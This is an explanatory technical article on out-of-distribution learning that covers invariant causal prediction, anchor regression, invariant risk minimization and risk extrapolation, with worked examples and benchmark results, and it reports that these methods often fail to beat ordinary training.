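# Invariance-based and causal methods for out-of-distribution learning, and why they rarely beat ordinary training

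## Environments, spurious features and prediction from causes

Invariance-based and causal methods are machine learning techniques for building models that still predict well when the data change. A model learns regularities from its training data, and these carry over to new data from the same source. If the new data come from a different source, such as another hospital or the same hospital ten years later, some of the regularities may weaken or even reverse. From about 2015, statisticians and computer scientists working on causality began to propose training methods designed to keep only the relationships that hold across sources, and they proved theorems about how well the resulting models would do on new data. However, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of large comparative studies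 as mixed or negative, with these methods often failing to beat simple baselines.

Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the problem with a translation program. If the program learned from United Nations documents and then translates new ones, the problem is in-distribution, because the same process produced both sets of text. If ordinary users send it their own sentences, which are more colloquial and use words with different frequencies, the problem becomes out-of-distribution (OOD). Arjovsky adds that nobody can solve OOD problems in general, because the test data could be unrelated to anything in the training data. Every method in this field therefore assumes that something stays the same, and most of the arguments are about whether that assumption is true of real data.

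### Ordinary training and the cow on the beach

The textbook name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the data and picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ stands for the features of example $i$ (its measurements, or its pixels), $y_i$ is the label to predict, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction is. Any feature that lowers this average is useful to ERM, whatever the reason for its connection to the label.

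*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of how relying on spurious features can make a classifier fail. In this thought experiment, someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it could reduce its training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels.

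*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence but left "cow" out of its top five labels for cows at the seaside. Besides this anecdote, the paper describes a controlled test. Beery and colleagues took images from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest, trained a classifier on images from ten of those places, and tested it both there, on other days, and at nine places it had never seen. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the scenery clearly mattered. But the error at new places was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so the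 background is probably not the full explanation.

An environment, often called a "domain" in the literature, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one camera location, one hospital or one country. In the thought experiment, cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. This difference is a clue that grass is a spurious feature, since the link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries. ERM pools the two countries' pictures, which removes this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the routine practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets removes it too.

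Learning from several environments in order to predict well in an unseen one goes by the name of domain generalization. The usual formal target is the worst case,

$$\max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

the model's average loss in whichever environment $e$ suits it least. The candidates for $e$ include environments that nobody has observed. Much hangs on that maximum. A model with the best worst case may be mediocre on an average day.

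In this vocabulary, shape is an invariant feature because its relationship to the label is the same in every environment considered. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but the relationship can weaken or reverse elsewhere. The word "spurious" is a bit loose, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) avoid it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* because people also apply it to features that the label causes, such as the symptoms of a disease, whose correlation with the label is not spurious. Only the stability of the correlation matters for prediction.

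Discarding an unstable feature can also make predictions worse. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give a version of the example in which 95% of animals stand on their typical background in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background, which is the right choice if the next environment has cows on sand and camels on grass. But if the typical pairing holds there more than half the time, the background is still informative, and a model without it may well predict worse.

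### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution of features $x$ and label $y$ has two factorizations, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and the standard taxonomy classifies shifts by which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift**: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night.
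- **Label shift**: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms remain what they were.
- **Concept shift**: $p(y \mid x)$ changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) connects it with classes whose meaning depends on a frame of reference. Strict definitions also hold $p(x)$ fixed, though in practice both usually move together.

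Covariate shift is less harmful than concept shift because the best prediction for a given $x$ stays the same. A flexible enough model will still learn it, given enough data from the region where the test inputs lie. Under concept shift, the best prediction itself changes, so more data from the old environments only gives a more precise estimate of the old one.

The kind of shift depends on which features one looks at. If the only feature is background colour, the move from pasture to beach is a concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given "beige" has gone up, whereas if the only feature is body shape, it is at most a covariate shift. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) accordingly assumes only that covariate shift holds for some subset of the features. Causal theory offers a candidate for that subset.

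### Structural causal models and the central hope

A structural causal model is a set of equations that generates each variable from its direct causes and some noise. The equations have a direction, so "severity of illness = exposure + noise" means that changing the exposure changes the severity, not the other way round. An intervention is an outside change to how a variable is generated that leaves the other equations as they were. It can fix the variable at a set value, shift it, or make it noisier.

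The field's central hope follows from that definition. Suppose environments differ only because of interventions on variables other than the label. Then the equation that generates the label is the same everywhere, and so is the distribution of the label given its direct causes. A predictor built on those causes therefore keeps working when everything else changes. Economists were already calling this property "autonomy" in the 1940s. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues explain the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what one feeds into it.

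Many classifiers, however, seem to predict a cause from its effects, as *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) had earlier drawn attention to such problems. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is one. The cow example is arguably another, since being a cow gives the animal its shape. In these problems the inputs may not include the label's direct causes, so any stability the inputs have must come from somewhere else.

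A small example, simplified from one by Arjovsky and colleagues, shows both the hope and its price:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,1), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,1), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, s^2).$$

For example, $Y$ could be the severity of an illness, $X_1$ exposure to its cause, and $X_2$ a laboratory test reading. The variance $s^2$ of the test's error depends on the hospital's equipment, so each hospital is an environment with its own $s^2$.

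The causal predictor is simply $X_1$. It misses only the noise in $Y$, so its mean squared error is 1 in every hospital.

Now fit a predictor on both features. Once $X_1$ is known, $Y$ has mean $X_1$ and variance 1, and $X_2$ is an independent reading of $Y$ with error variance $s^2$. The best combination weights the two inversely to their variances, which gives $(s^2 X_1 + X_2)/(1+s^2)$. For a training hospital with $s^2 = 1$ this is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. Its error is half the noise in $Y$ minus half the noise in the test, so the mean squared error at any other hospital is

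$$0.25\,(1 + s^2).$$

At the home hospital, the fitted predictor's error is 0.5, half the causal predictor's. The fitted predictor has the lower error until $s^2$ reaches 3. Its error is 2.5 at a hospital with $s^2 = 9$ and grows without limit as $s^2$ increases. Other interventions can also raise its error. For example, if a hospital's software flips the sign of the test, so that $X_2 = -Y + N(0,1)$, the fitted predictor's error is 3.5, while the causal predictor's is still 1.

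Pooling data from several hospitals helps up to a point. If the average test variance across equal-sized training hospitals is $v$, ERM puts weight $1/(1+v)$ on the test, and this predictor beats the causal one until $s^2$ passes $2v + 1$. With training variances of 1 and 9, the average is 5 and the break-even point is 11. Varied data therefore move ordinary training towards the causal answer without any causal reasoning, but never all the way.

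The causal predictor is also not the best predictor in any single hospital. With weights tuned to that hospital, a predictor using both features has an error of $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is always below the causal predictor's error of 1. The test remains informative in every hospital in this model, and the fitted predictor fails because it uses one hospital's weights in another.

### Invariant causal prediction

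So far the causes were known. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed to find them by running the argument backwards. If the label's distribution given its direct causes is the same in every environment, then one can search for sets of features with that property. Their method, invariant causal prediction, goes like this:

1. Take every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty set. For each one, test the hypothesis that the label depends on $S$ in the same way in all environments: the same regression coefficients, and the same distribution of residuals (what is left of $Y$ after subtracting the prediction).
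2. Keep each subset for which the test does not reject the hypothesis at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Output the features that belong to all of the kept subsets, that is, their intersection.

Peters and colleagues offer a quick version of the test that fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

In the hospital example, let the two environments be hospitals A and B. In hospital A, $X_1$ has variance 1 and $s^2 = 1$. In hospital B, patients' exposures vary more and the test is worse, so both variances are 4. With unlimited data, the four subsets give the following results.

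| Subset | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 | no |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| $X_2$ | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.22 | no |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |

Only $\{X_1\}$ survives, and the method has found the cause.

The guarantee depends on taking the intersection of the kept subsets. Let $S^*$ be the set of true direct causes. The test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If $S^*$ is kept, the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the output contains no false causes. This holds without knowing what the interventions were or which variables they targeted, as long as they did not change the label's equation.

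The guarantee sets no minimum on how many true causes the method finds. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. Adding environments never shrinks the set of causes that the data identify, but it enlarges the set only if the environments differ in the right ways. Suppose the two hospitals differ only in the quality of the test. Then $Y$ has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes along with $\{X_1\}$, and the intersection is empty. Suppose instead that they differ only in the variance of $X_1$. Then $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ both pass, and their intersection is $\{X_1\}$, the right answer. More generally, Peters and colleagues note that intervening on the label's effects only rules those variables out as causes, whereas a single intervention on a suitable cause can reveal the whole set. Gu and colleagues say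 that in most cases where the interventions are insufficient, the output is empty.

Searching for invariant subsets also takes a lot of computation, because $p$ features have $2^p$ subsets, which is more than a billion at $p = 30$. Screening out irrelevant features beforehand or capping the number of causes shortens the search but does not remove the difficulty. Gu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relations and perfect knowledge of the covariances. Ordinary linear regression can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the number of features, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do the same for every instance of this problem.

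Arjovsky and colleagues also object that the method requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment. If illness is less predictable in one hospital, so that the noise in $Y$ has a larger variance there, the test rejects the true cause even though its coefficient is the same there.

### The minimax theorem for causal coefficients

Suppose the causes are known after all, with their coefficients. In what sense is it best to predict from them? The answer is a minimax theorem, which concerns the smallest achievable worst case. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state it compactly:

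$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big],$$

where $Q$ ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce. The theorem assumes that the features include all direct causes of the label, that no intervention touches the label's own equation, and that interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large.

In the hospital example the proof takes two lines. A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has mean squared error

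$$(1-a-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) + (1-b)^2 + b^2 s^2.$$

If $b \neq 0$, the error grows without limit as a hospital's test gets worse. If $b = 0$ but $a \neq 1$, it grows without limit as the variance of $X_1$ increases. So only the causal predictor, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, has a bounded worst-case error.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a version that does not mention causes. If a subset of features has an invariant relationship to the label, predicting from that subset is minimax optimal over all test distributions that share the relationship. One can use training data to check that the relationship is invariant across the training environments, but not that it extends to the test environment. That has to be assumed, and they doubt that any non-trivial statement about domain generalization is possible without a similar assumption.

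Each of the theorem's assumptions can fail, with different consequences.

Some direct causes of the label may be missing from the features. Usually the missing cause is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the features and the label. Londschien and colleagues give a medical example. Vasopressor drugs raise blood pressure, and that should hold in any hospital. But doctors give them to the sickest patients, so their use also correlates with death, and this correlation depends on prescribing policy. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, showed that the causal function can remain minimax optimal despite hidden confounders, for example if one of the possible interventions cuts the link between confounder and features. But hidden confounders make the causal function harder to learn, because regressing the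 label on the features no longer recovers it.

*The label's own equation may change.* Diagnostic criteria get revised, and treatments improve. The theorem does not cover such cases.

*Interventions may be limited in size.* This is the assumption that matters most in practice. Suppose the hospital's engineers know that $s^2$ never exceeds 9. The predictor $0.9X_1 + 0.1X_2$ then has a worst-case error of 0.9, which beats the causal predictor's 1. For any finite bound, some predictor of this kind beats the causal one, though the gain shrinks as the bound grows. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in general, a minimax predictor for some set of interventions does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case, as long as the real interventions stay inside that set. They warn that it can do worse if the interventions fall outside the set. Here, the predictor chosen for $s^2 \le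 9$ does worse than the causal one once $s^2$ passes 19.

How large the shifts are is an empirical question. Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that causal features are the best choice only when the shift is strong, and then tested such features on 16 real prediction tasks, with discouraging results. Predictors can also be judged by their average performance rather than their worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a model in which the strength of a non-causal feature's link to the label varies randomly between tasks. The invariant predictor beats pooling on average if the link averages out to zero, but otherwise only if its strength varies enough between tasks.

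### Anchor regression

If ERM guards against too little and the causal predictor against too much, a compromise is the obvious thing to try. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, built one for linear models. It needs an anchor, meaning an observed variable that shifts the system from outside and that nothing in the system influences. The anchor can be as simple as a record of which environment each example came from. In that case, as Londschien and colleagues write it out, the method chooses coefficients $b$ to minimize

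$$\sum_{e} \Big[ \sum_{i \in e} r_i^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_e\, \bar{r}_e^{\,2} \Big], \qquad r_i = y_i - x_i^\top b,$$

where $n_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$ and $\bar{r}_e$ is their average residual. The sum of $r_i^2$ is ordinary least squares. The other term is a penalty on predictions that run systematically too high in one environment and too low in another. The user sets its strength $\gamma$.

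At $\gamma = 1$ the penalty vanishes and the method is plain ERM with squared loss. As $\gamma \to \infty$, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, an old technique from econometrics that uses only the variation in the features that comes from the anchor. If the anchor affects the label only through the features, that regression recovers the causal coefficients even with a hidden confounder.

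Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with one feature $X$, a hidden confounder $H$, and an anchor $A$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance:

$$X = A + H + N(0,1), \qquad Y = X + 2H + N(0,1), \qquad H \sim N(0,1).$$

The causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives about 1.67, because $H$ raises both $X$ and $Y$. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives about 1.29. If a fixed shift of size $t$ replaces $A$ at test time, the equations give the following mean squared errors.

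| Push $t$ | Least squares | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Least squares is the best of the three for pushes up to about 1.5, anchor regression for pushes between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal coefficient for larger pushes.

The main theorem makes the pattern exact for linear structural causal models. The penalized training loss equals the worst-case error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, with squared size up to $\gamma$ times what was seen in training. In the example, setting $\gamma = 5$ covers pushes up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones.

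The direction of a shift matters at least as much as its size. If the training hospitals differed only in their laboratory equipment, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a change in prescribing policy. But the theorem still holds when the anchor acts directly on the hidden confounder or even on the label, whereas the minimax theorem for causal coefficients assumes that it does not. In these cases, anchor regression no longer recovers causal effects, but it still protects against further shifts of the kind seen in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the confounder shifts and the true causal effect predicts worse than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

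Londschien and colleagues tested the method on 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases on three continents, together with a version based on decision trees that lacks the linear theorem's guarantee. The databases they set aside as truly out-of-distribution included one from a children's hospital in China, whereas most of the others excluded children. Both versions of the method improved predictions on unseen databases, mainly on the ones least like the training data. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory, since the penalty helps when shifts are large but does little when they are small.

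All of these methods start from a table whose columns are candidate causes, but the raw features of a photograph of a cow are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues call it awkward to assume a meaningful causal graph among pixels, so they set out to learn the invariant features instead.

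## The objective of invariant risk minimization, with a worked example

In image data each variable is a pixel, and a cow may appear on the left of one picture and on the right of the next. Arjovsky therefore argues that no fixed subset of pixels can have the stable relationship to the label that invariant causal prediction searches for. The causes and effects are in the scene itself, and the image records them in scrambled form.

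Arjovsky also objects on statistical grounds. If the linear model is slightly wrong and no subset is exactly invariant, the older method's tests may reject every subset, leaving not even an approximately good predictor.

To learn features instead, invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ could be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it.

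### The two-level objective

Write $R_e(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ in environment $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues pose the problem

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Without the constraint, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint is that, with $\Phi$ fixed, refitting the classifier on any one environment's data cannot lower that environment's loss below what $w$ achieves. The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving a separate minimization for each environment inside the main one.

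For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier on top of a set of features outputs the expected label given those features. The constraint is therefore equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. This is weaker than the requirement in invariant causal prediction, because only the mean of the label has to match. A hospital where illness is less predictable no longer rules out the true cause. The condition is also empty wherever two environments have no feature values in common.

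When several sets of features are invariant, IRM uses the set that predicts best instead of their intersection, which can help or hurt in the hospital example. If two hospitals differ only in the accuracy of their test, IRM returns the causal predictor $X_1$, where the older method returned nothing. If they differ only in how much $X_1$ varies, IRM selects the pair $\{X_1, X_2\}$ because it has lower error, and so relies on a test reading that will cause errors at a hospital with worse equipment.

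### From the constraint to IRMv1

Training a neural network under a constraint that contains an optimization problem is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived a penalty in three steps to replace the constraint.

The penalty has to measure how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The gradient of $R_e$ with respect to $w$ is a smooth measure, and for a linear classifier and a convex loss it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. The distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier is a more obvious measure, but it can be discontinuous. Suppose $\Phi$ multiplies the unstable feature $X_2$ by a factor $c$. As $c$ shrinks, each environment's best classifier needs an ever larger weight on that feature to compensate. The distance therefore grows until it suddenly drops at $c = 0$, and gradient descent will not find that low value.

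Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so $w$ is redundant. An optimizer could keep shrinking $\Phi$ in this way to push the penalty towards zero without learning anything. Fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$ prevents this.

Finally, for linear classifiers the fixed $w$ can be a single number. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that one can write any linear invariant predictor as a one-dimensional representation times $w = 1$. So $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, $w$ becomes a dummy multiplier, and the practical objective, IRMv1, is

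$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ changes as one scales up all the predictions slightly. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

With two hospitals whose test variances are 1 and 9, ERM gives $(5X_1 + X_2)/6$, and the derivative is $-0.22$ at the first hospital and $+0.22$ at the second. Scaling the predictions up would reduce the loss at the first hospital, and scaling them down would reduce it at the second. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled average, which is why ERM learns this predictor, but IRMv1 squares each one before adding them. Among predictors of the form $aX_1 + bX_2$, only the causal predictor, $X_1$, and the predictor that always outputs zero have a derivative of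 zero at both hospitals, and the loss term favours the causal one.

IRMv1 remains the usual practical form of the method, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies it to shortcuts in text classification. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment and keep the batches separate.
2. Run each batch through $\Phi$, multiply the outputs by $w = 1$, and compute the loss of every example.
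3. Split each batch in two, compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$ on each half, and multiply the two results. Squaring a single noisy derivative would overestimate the penalty on average, while the product of two independent estimates does not.
4. Add up the environments' average losses, plus $\lambda$ times these products.
5. Backpropagate through the total and update the parameters of $\Phi$. For the penalty this means differentiating a derivative. The multiplier $w$ stays at 1.

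The penalty often has a very large weight. The sample code by Arjovsky and colleagues multiplies the loss term by 0.00001, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 100,000.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with a built-in spurious feature:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
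2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the label to predict.
3. Choose a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, then swap it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test environment.

The shape of the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Without the label noise, a network could reach perfect accuracy from shape alone, and colour would help it much less.

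| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM did far worse than guessing because it relied mostly on colour. IRM came within about six points of a network trained without colour. Its accuracy still dropped by four points between training and test, so it probably relied somewhat on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also observed that its invariance was imperfect.

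*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out a bigger problem with the comparison: the original experiment chose IRM's hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's were arbitrary. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can learn to use the digit's shape under some settings, but not that anyone could have found those settings without the test data. Researchers still use the task, some more carefully. For example, *GRIT* (2025) keeps the original noise rates but validates on colour-swap rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, far from the reversed test environment.

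### The same problem with two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to a problem small enough to solve by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The "shape" $X_1$ equals $Y$ except with probability $\alpha$, and the "colour" $X_2$ equals $Y$ except with probability $\beta$. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha, \beta)$. The training environments are $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, the loss is half the squared error, and there is unlimited data.

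ERM predicts the expected label in the pooled data, where colour is wrong 15% of the time. For example, both bits are $+1$ with probability $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ if the label is $+1$, and with probability $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$ if it is $-1$. The expected label is the difference of these probabilities divided by their sum, or 0.889. The other entries follow the same way.

| Shape $X_1$ | Colour $X_2$ | ERM prediction | IRM prediction |
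|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

The sign of the prediction always follows colour under ERM and shape under IRM. We can see why IRM cannot use colour by comparing, between the two training environments, the expected label given whatever the representation keeps.

| What the representation keeps | Expected label, $\beta = 0.1$ | Expected label, $\beta = 0.2$ |
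|---|---|---|
| Shape is +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour is +1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both are +1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Shape is +1, colour is −1 | −0.5 | −0.14 |

A classifier that sees only colour should output 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so no single colour-only classifier is optimal in both. Using shape as well as colour doesn't fix this. Kamath and colleagues proved that, for any two environments with different values of $\beta$, only two predictors satisfy the full constraint, the one based on shape and the one that always outputs zero. IRM selects the shape predictor because it has the lower loss.

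| Environment | ERM | IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, (0.25, 0.1) | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Training, (0.25, 0.2) | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Test, (0.25, 0.9) | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

With colour reversed, ERM does about twice as badly as a predictor that ignores its input, but that reversal is extreme. ERM's loss rises linearly with $\beta$ and passes IRM's only at about $\beta = 0.30$. If colour became somewhat less reliable than in training, say wrong a quarter of the time, ERM would still be the better choice. The hospital example had a similar break-even point.

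IRMv1 has the same solution here when $\lambda$ is large, though gradient descent may not reach it. Consider predictors of the form $cX_1$, where $c = 0.5$ is the right answer. The derivative in the penalty is $c^2 - 0.5c$, which is zero at $c = 0$ and $c = 0.5$ but not in between, so the penalty rises and then falls as $c$ moves from 0 to 0.5. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 16, the rise outweighs the gain in accuracy, and a model that starts with $c$ near zero gets stuck there.

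That is probably one reason why people begin with ordinary training and add the penalty later. For its Colored MNIST experiments, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used ERM for the first 400 of 600 steps and tried values of $\lambda$ from 50 to 5,000. It suggests that such pretraining can replace more delicate schedules for the penalty's weight.

### Risk extrapolation

The best-known variant of IRM drops the classifier altogether and compares losses. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which minimizes

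$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(f)\big),$$

where the second term is the variance of the losses across the training environments.

The word "extrapolation" makes sense in the two-bit example, where ERM's loss rises from 0.167 to 0.269 as $\beta$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2. Extending that line to $\beta = 0.9$ gives 0.985, exactly the test loss. If a model has the same loss in both training environments, its line is flat, and a larger shift in the same direction doesn't raise its loss. The shape predictor's line is flat, but its loss is higher than ERM's in both training environments, so its V-REx objective is lower than the ERM predictor's only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 120. Deliberately raising training losses is counter-intuitive, but Krueger and colleagues argue that good OOD performance can require it.

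On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% in the test environment with the hyperparameters from the original IRM experiment, so this score also benefits from tuning on the test set. (Under standardized tuning without test data, V-REx, IRM and ERM score almost the same.)

V-REx seems easier to train. Every predictor of the form $cX_1$ has equal losses in the two training environments, so the hump between $c = 0$ and $c = 0.5$ disappears. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the penalties for a simple linear model, and its formulas suggest that this advantage is general. When the weights are small, IRMv1's penalty on a feature depends on the average squared strength of its link to the label, so it penalizes stable features too. V-REx's penalty instead depends on how much that strength varies between environments, provided that a model with zero weights has the same loss in all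 of them. In experiments on recommender systems, *RMBRec* (2026) also found the variance penalty more stable than IRMv1's gradient penalty.

The drawback is that V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments even when they come from noise in the labels rather than a flaw in the model. Suppose the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 at one hospital and 4 at another. The causal predictor's losses are then 1 and 4, so V-REx penalizes it heavily, while its IRMv1 penalty is zero. In simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues had tested IRM on eight versions of a linear model similar to the hospital example, some with hidden confounders or scrambled features. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the same tasks, it handled the confounders but did poorly where the label noise differed between environments.

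V-REx handles covariate shift better than IRM. If only the mix of inputs changes, the full input already satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM adds nothing to ERM, whereas V-REx still pushes the model to reduce its loss where that loss is high. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between the training environments, and V-REx beat IRM on all three. But neither method was reliable. In a random search over 340 hyperparameter settings when the imbalance was strong, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did in only 2% to 24% of the trials, depending on the version.

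Krueger and colleagues also proved that equal losses across environments can identify causes. Their proof uses a linear model with three environments for each feature, each fixing that feature at a different value. A wrong predictor's loss is a quadratic function of the fixed value, and a quadratic cannot take the same value at three different points, so only the causal coefficients give equal losses in every environment. The proof assumes that the features include every cause of the label and that the label noise has constant size. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, still found the theoretical case for V-REx's penalty lacking, and proposed a slightly different penalty with a rule for setting its weight.

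### What the original theorem proves

The argument that IRM generalizes has two steps. The easy step is to show that if a predictor's features have the same relationship to the label in all environments, low training loss implies low loss in other environments. Arjovsky bounds the test loss by the training loss plus a constant times the departure from invariance. The hard step is to show that invariance in a few training environments extends to all environments.

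Arjovsky and colleagues proved the hard step for linear models. Their theorem assumes that the label is a linear function of some hidden stable features, plus noise that is independent of them. The observed input has $d$ dimensions and is a linear mixture of those stable features and other, unstable ones, from which it is possible to recover the stable ones. The unstable features may correlate with anything, including the noise. Let $\Phi$ be a matrix of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. If there are more than

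$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they are in "linear general position", then a predictor built on $\Phi$ that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

With ten inputs, a representation of rank 5 needs eight environments and a representation of rank 1 needs twenty. General position means, roughly, that each new environment differs from the others in a new way. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this condition fails only on a set of measure zero, so environments with randomly drawn covariances would satisfy it. Real environments may not. For example, hospitals that differ only in the accuracy of one test violate it for representations of rank 1, however many hospitals there are.

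Arjovsky and colleagues offered no such theorem for nonlinear representations, which were the reason for moving from columns to pixels. Arjovsky later stated one in his thesis, but it requires at least as many environments as the number of parameters divided by the number of features. A network with a million parameters and 100 features would need at least 10,000 environments. The theorem also assumes a nonlinear version of general position that Arjovsky could not show to hold in typical cases, and he called the result mostly illustrative.

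A more encouraging theorem in the same thesis covers problems built like Colored MNIST, with a binary label, a hidden cause, a binary effect, and an image that encodes both cause and effect without loss. Two environments are enough for these problems at almost any pair of colour-swap rates, however flexible the representation. But the theorem assumes the full constraint, which requires the expected label to match across environments at every feature value, while IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could satisfy both the loss term and this weaker check. Kamath and colleagues found one that does, again with only two bits.

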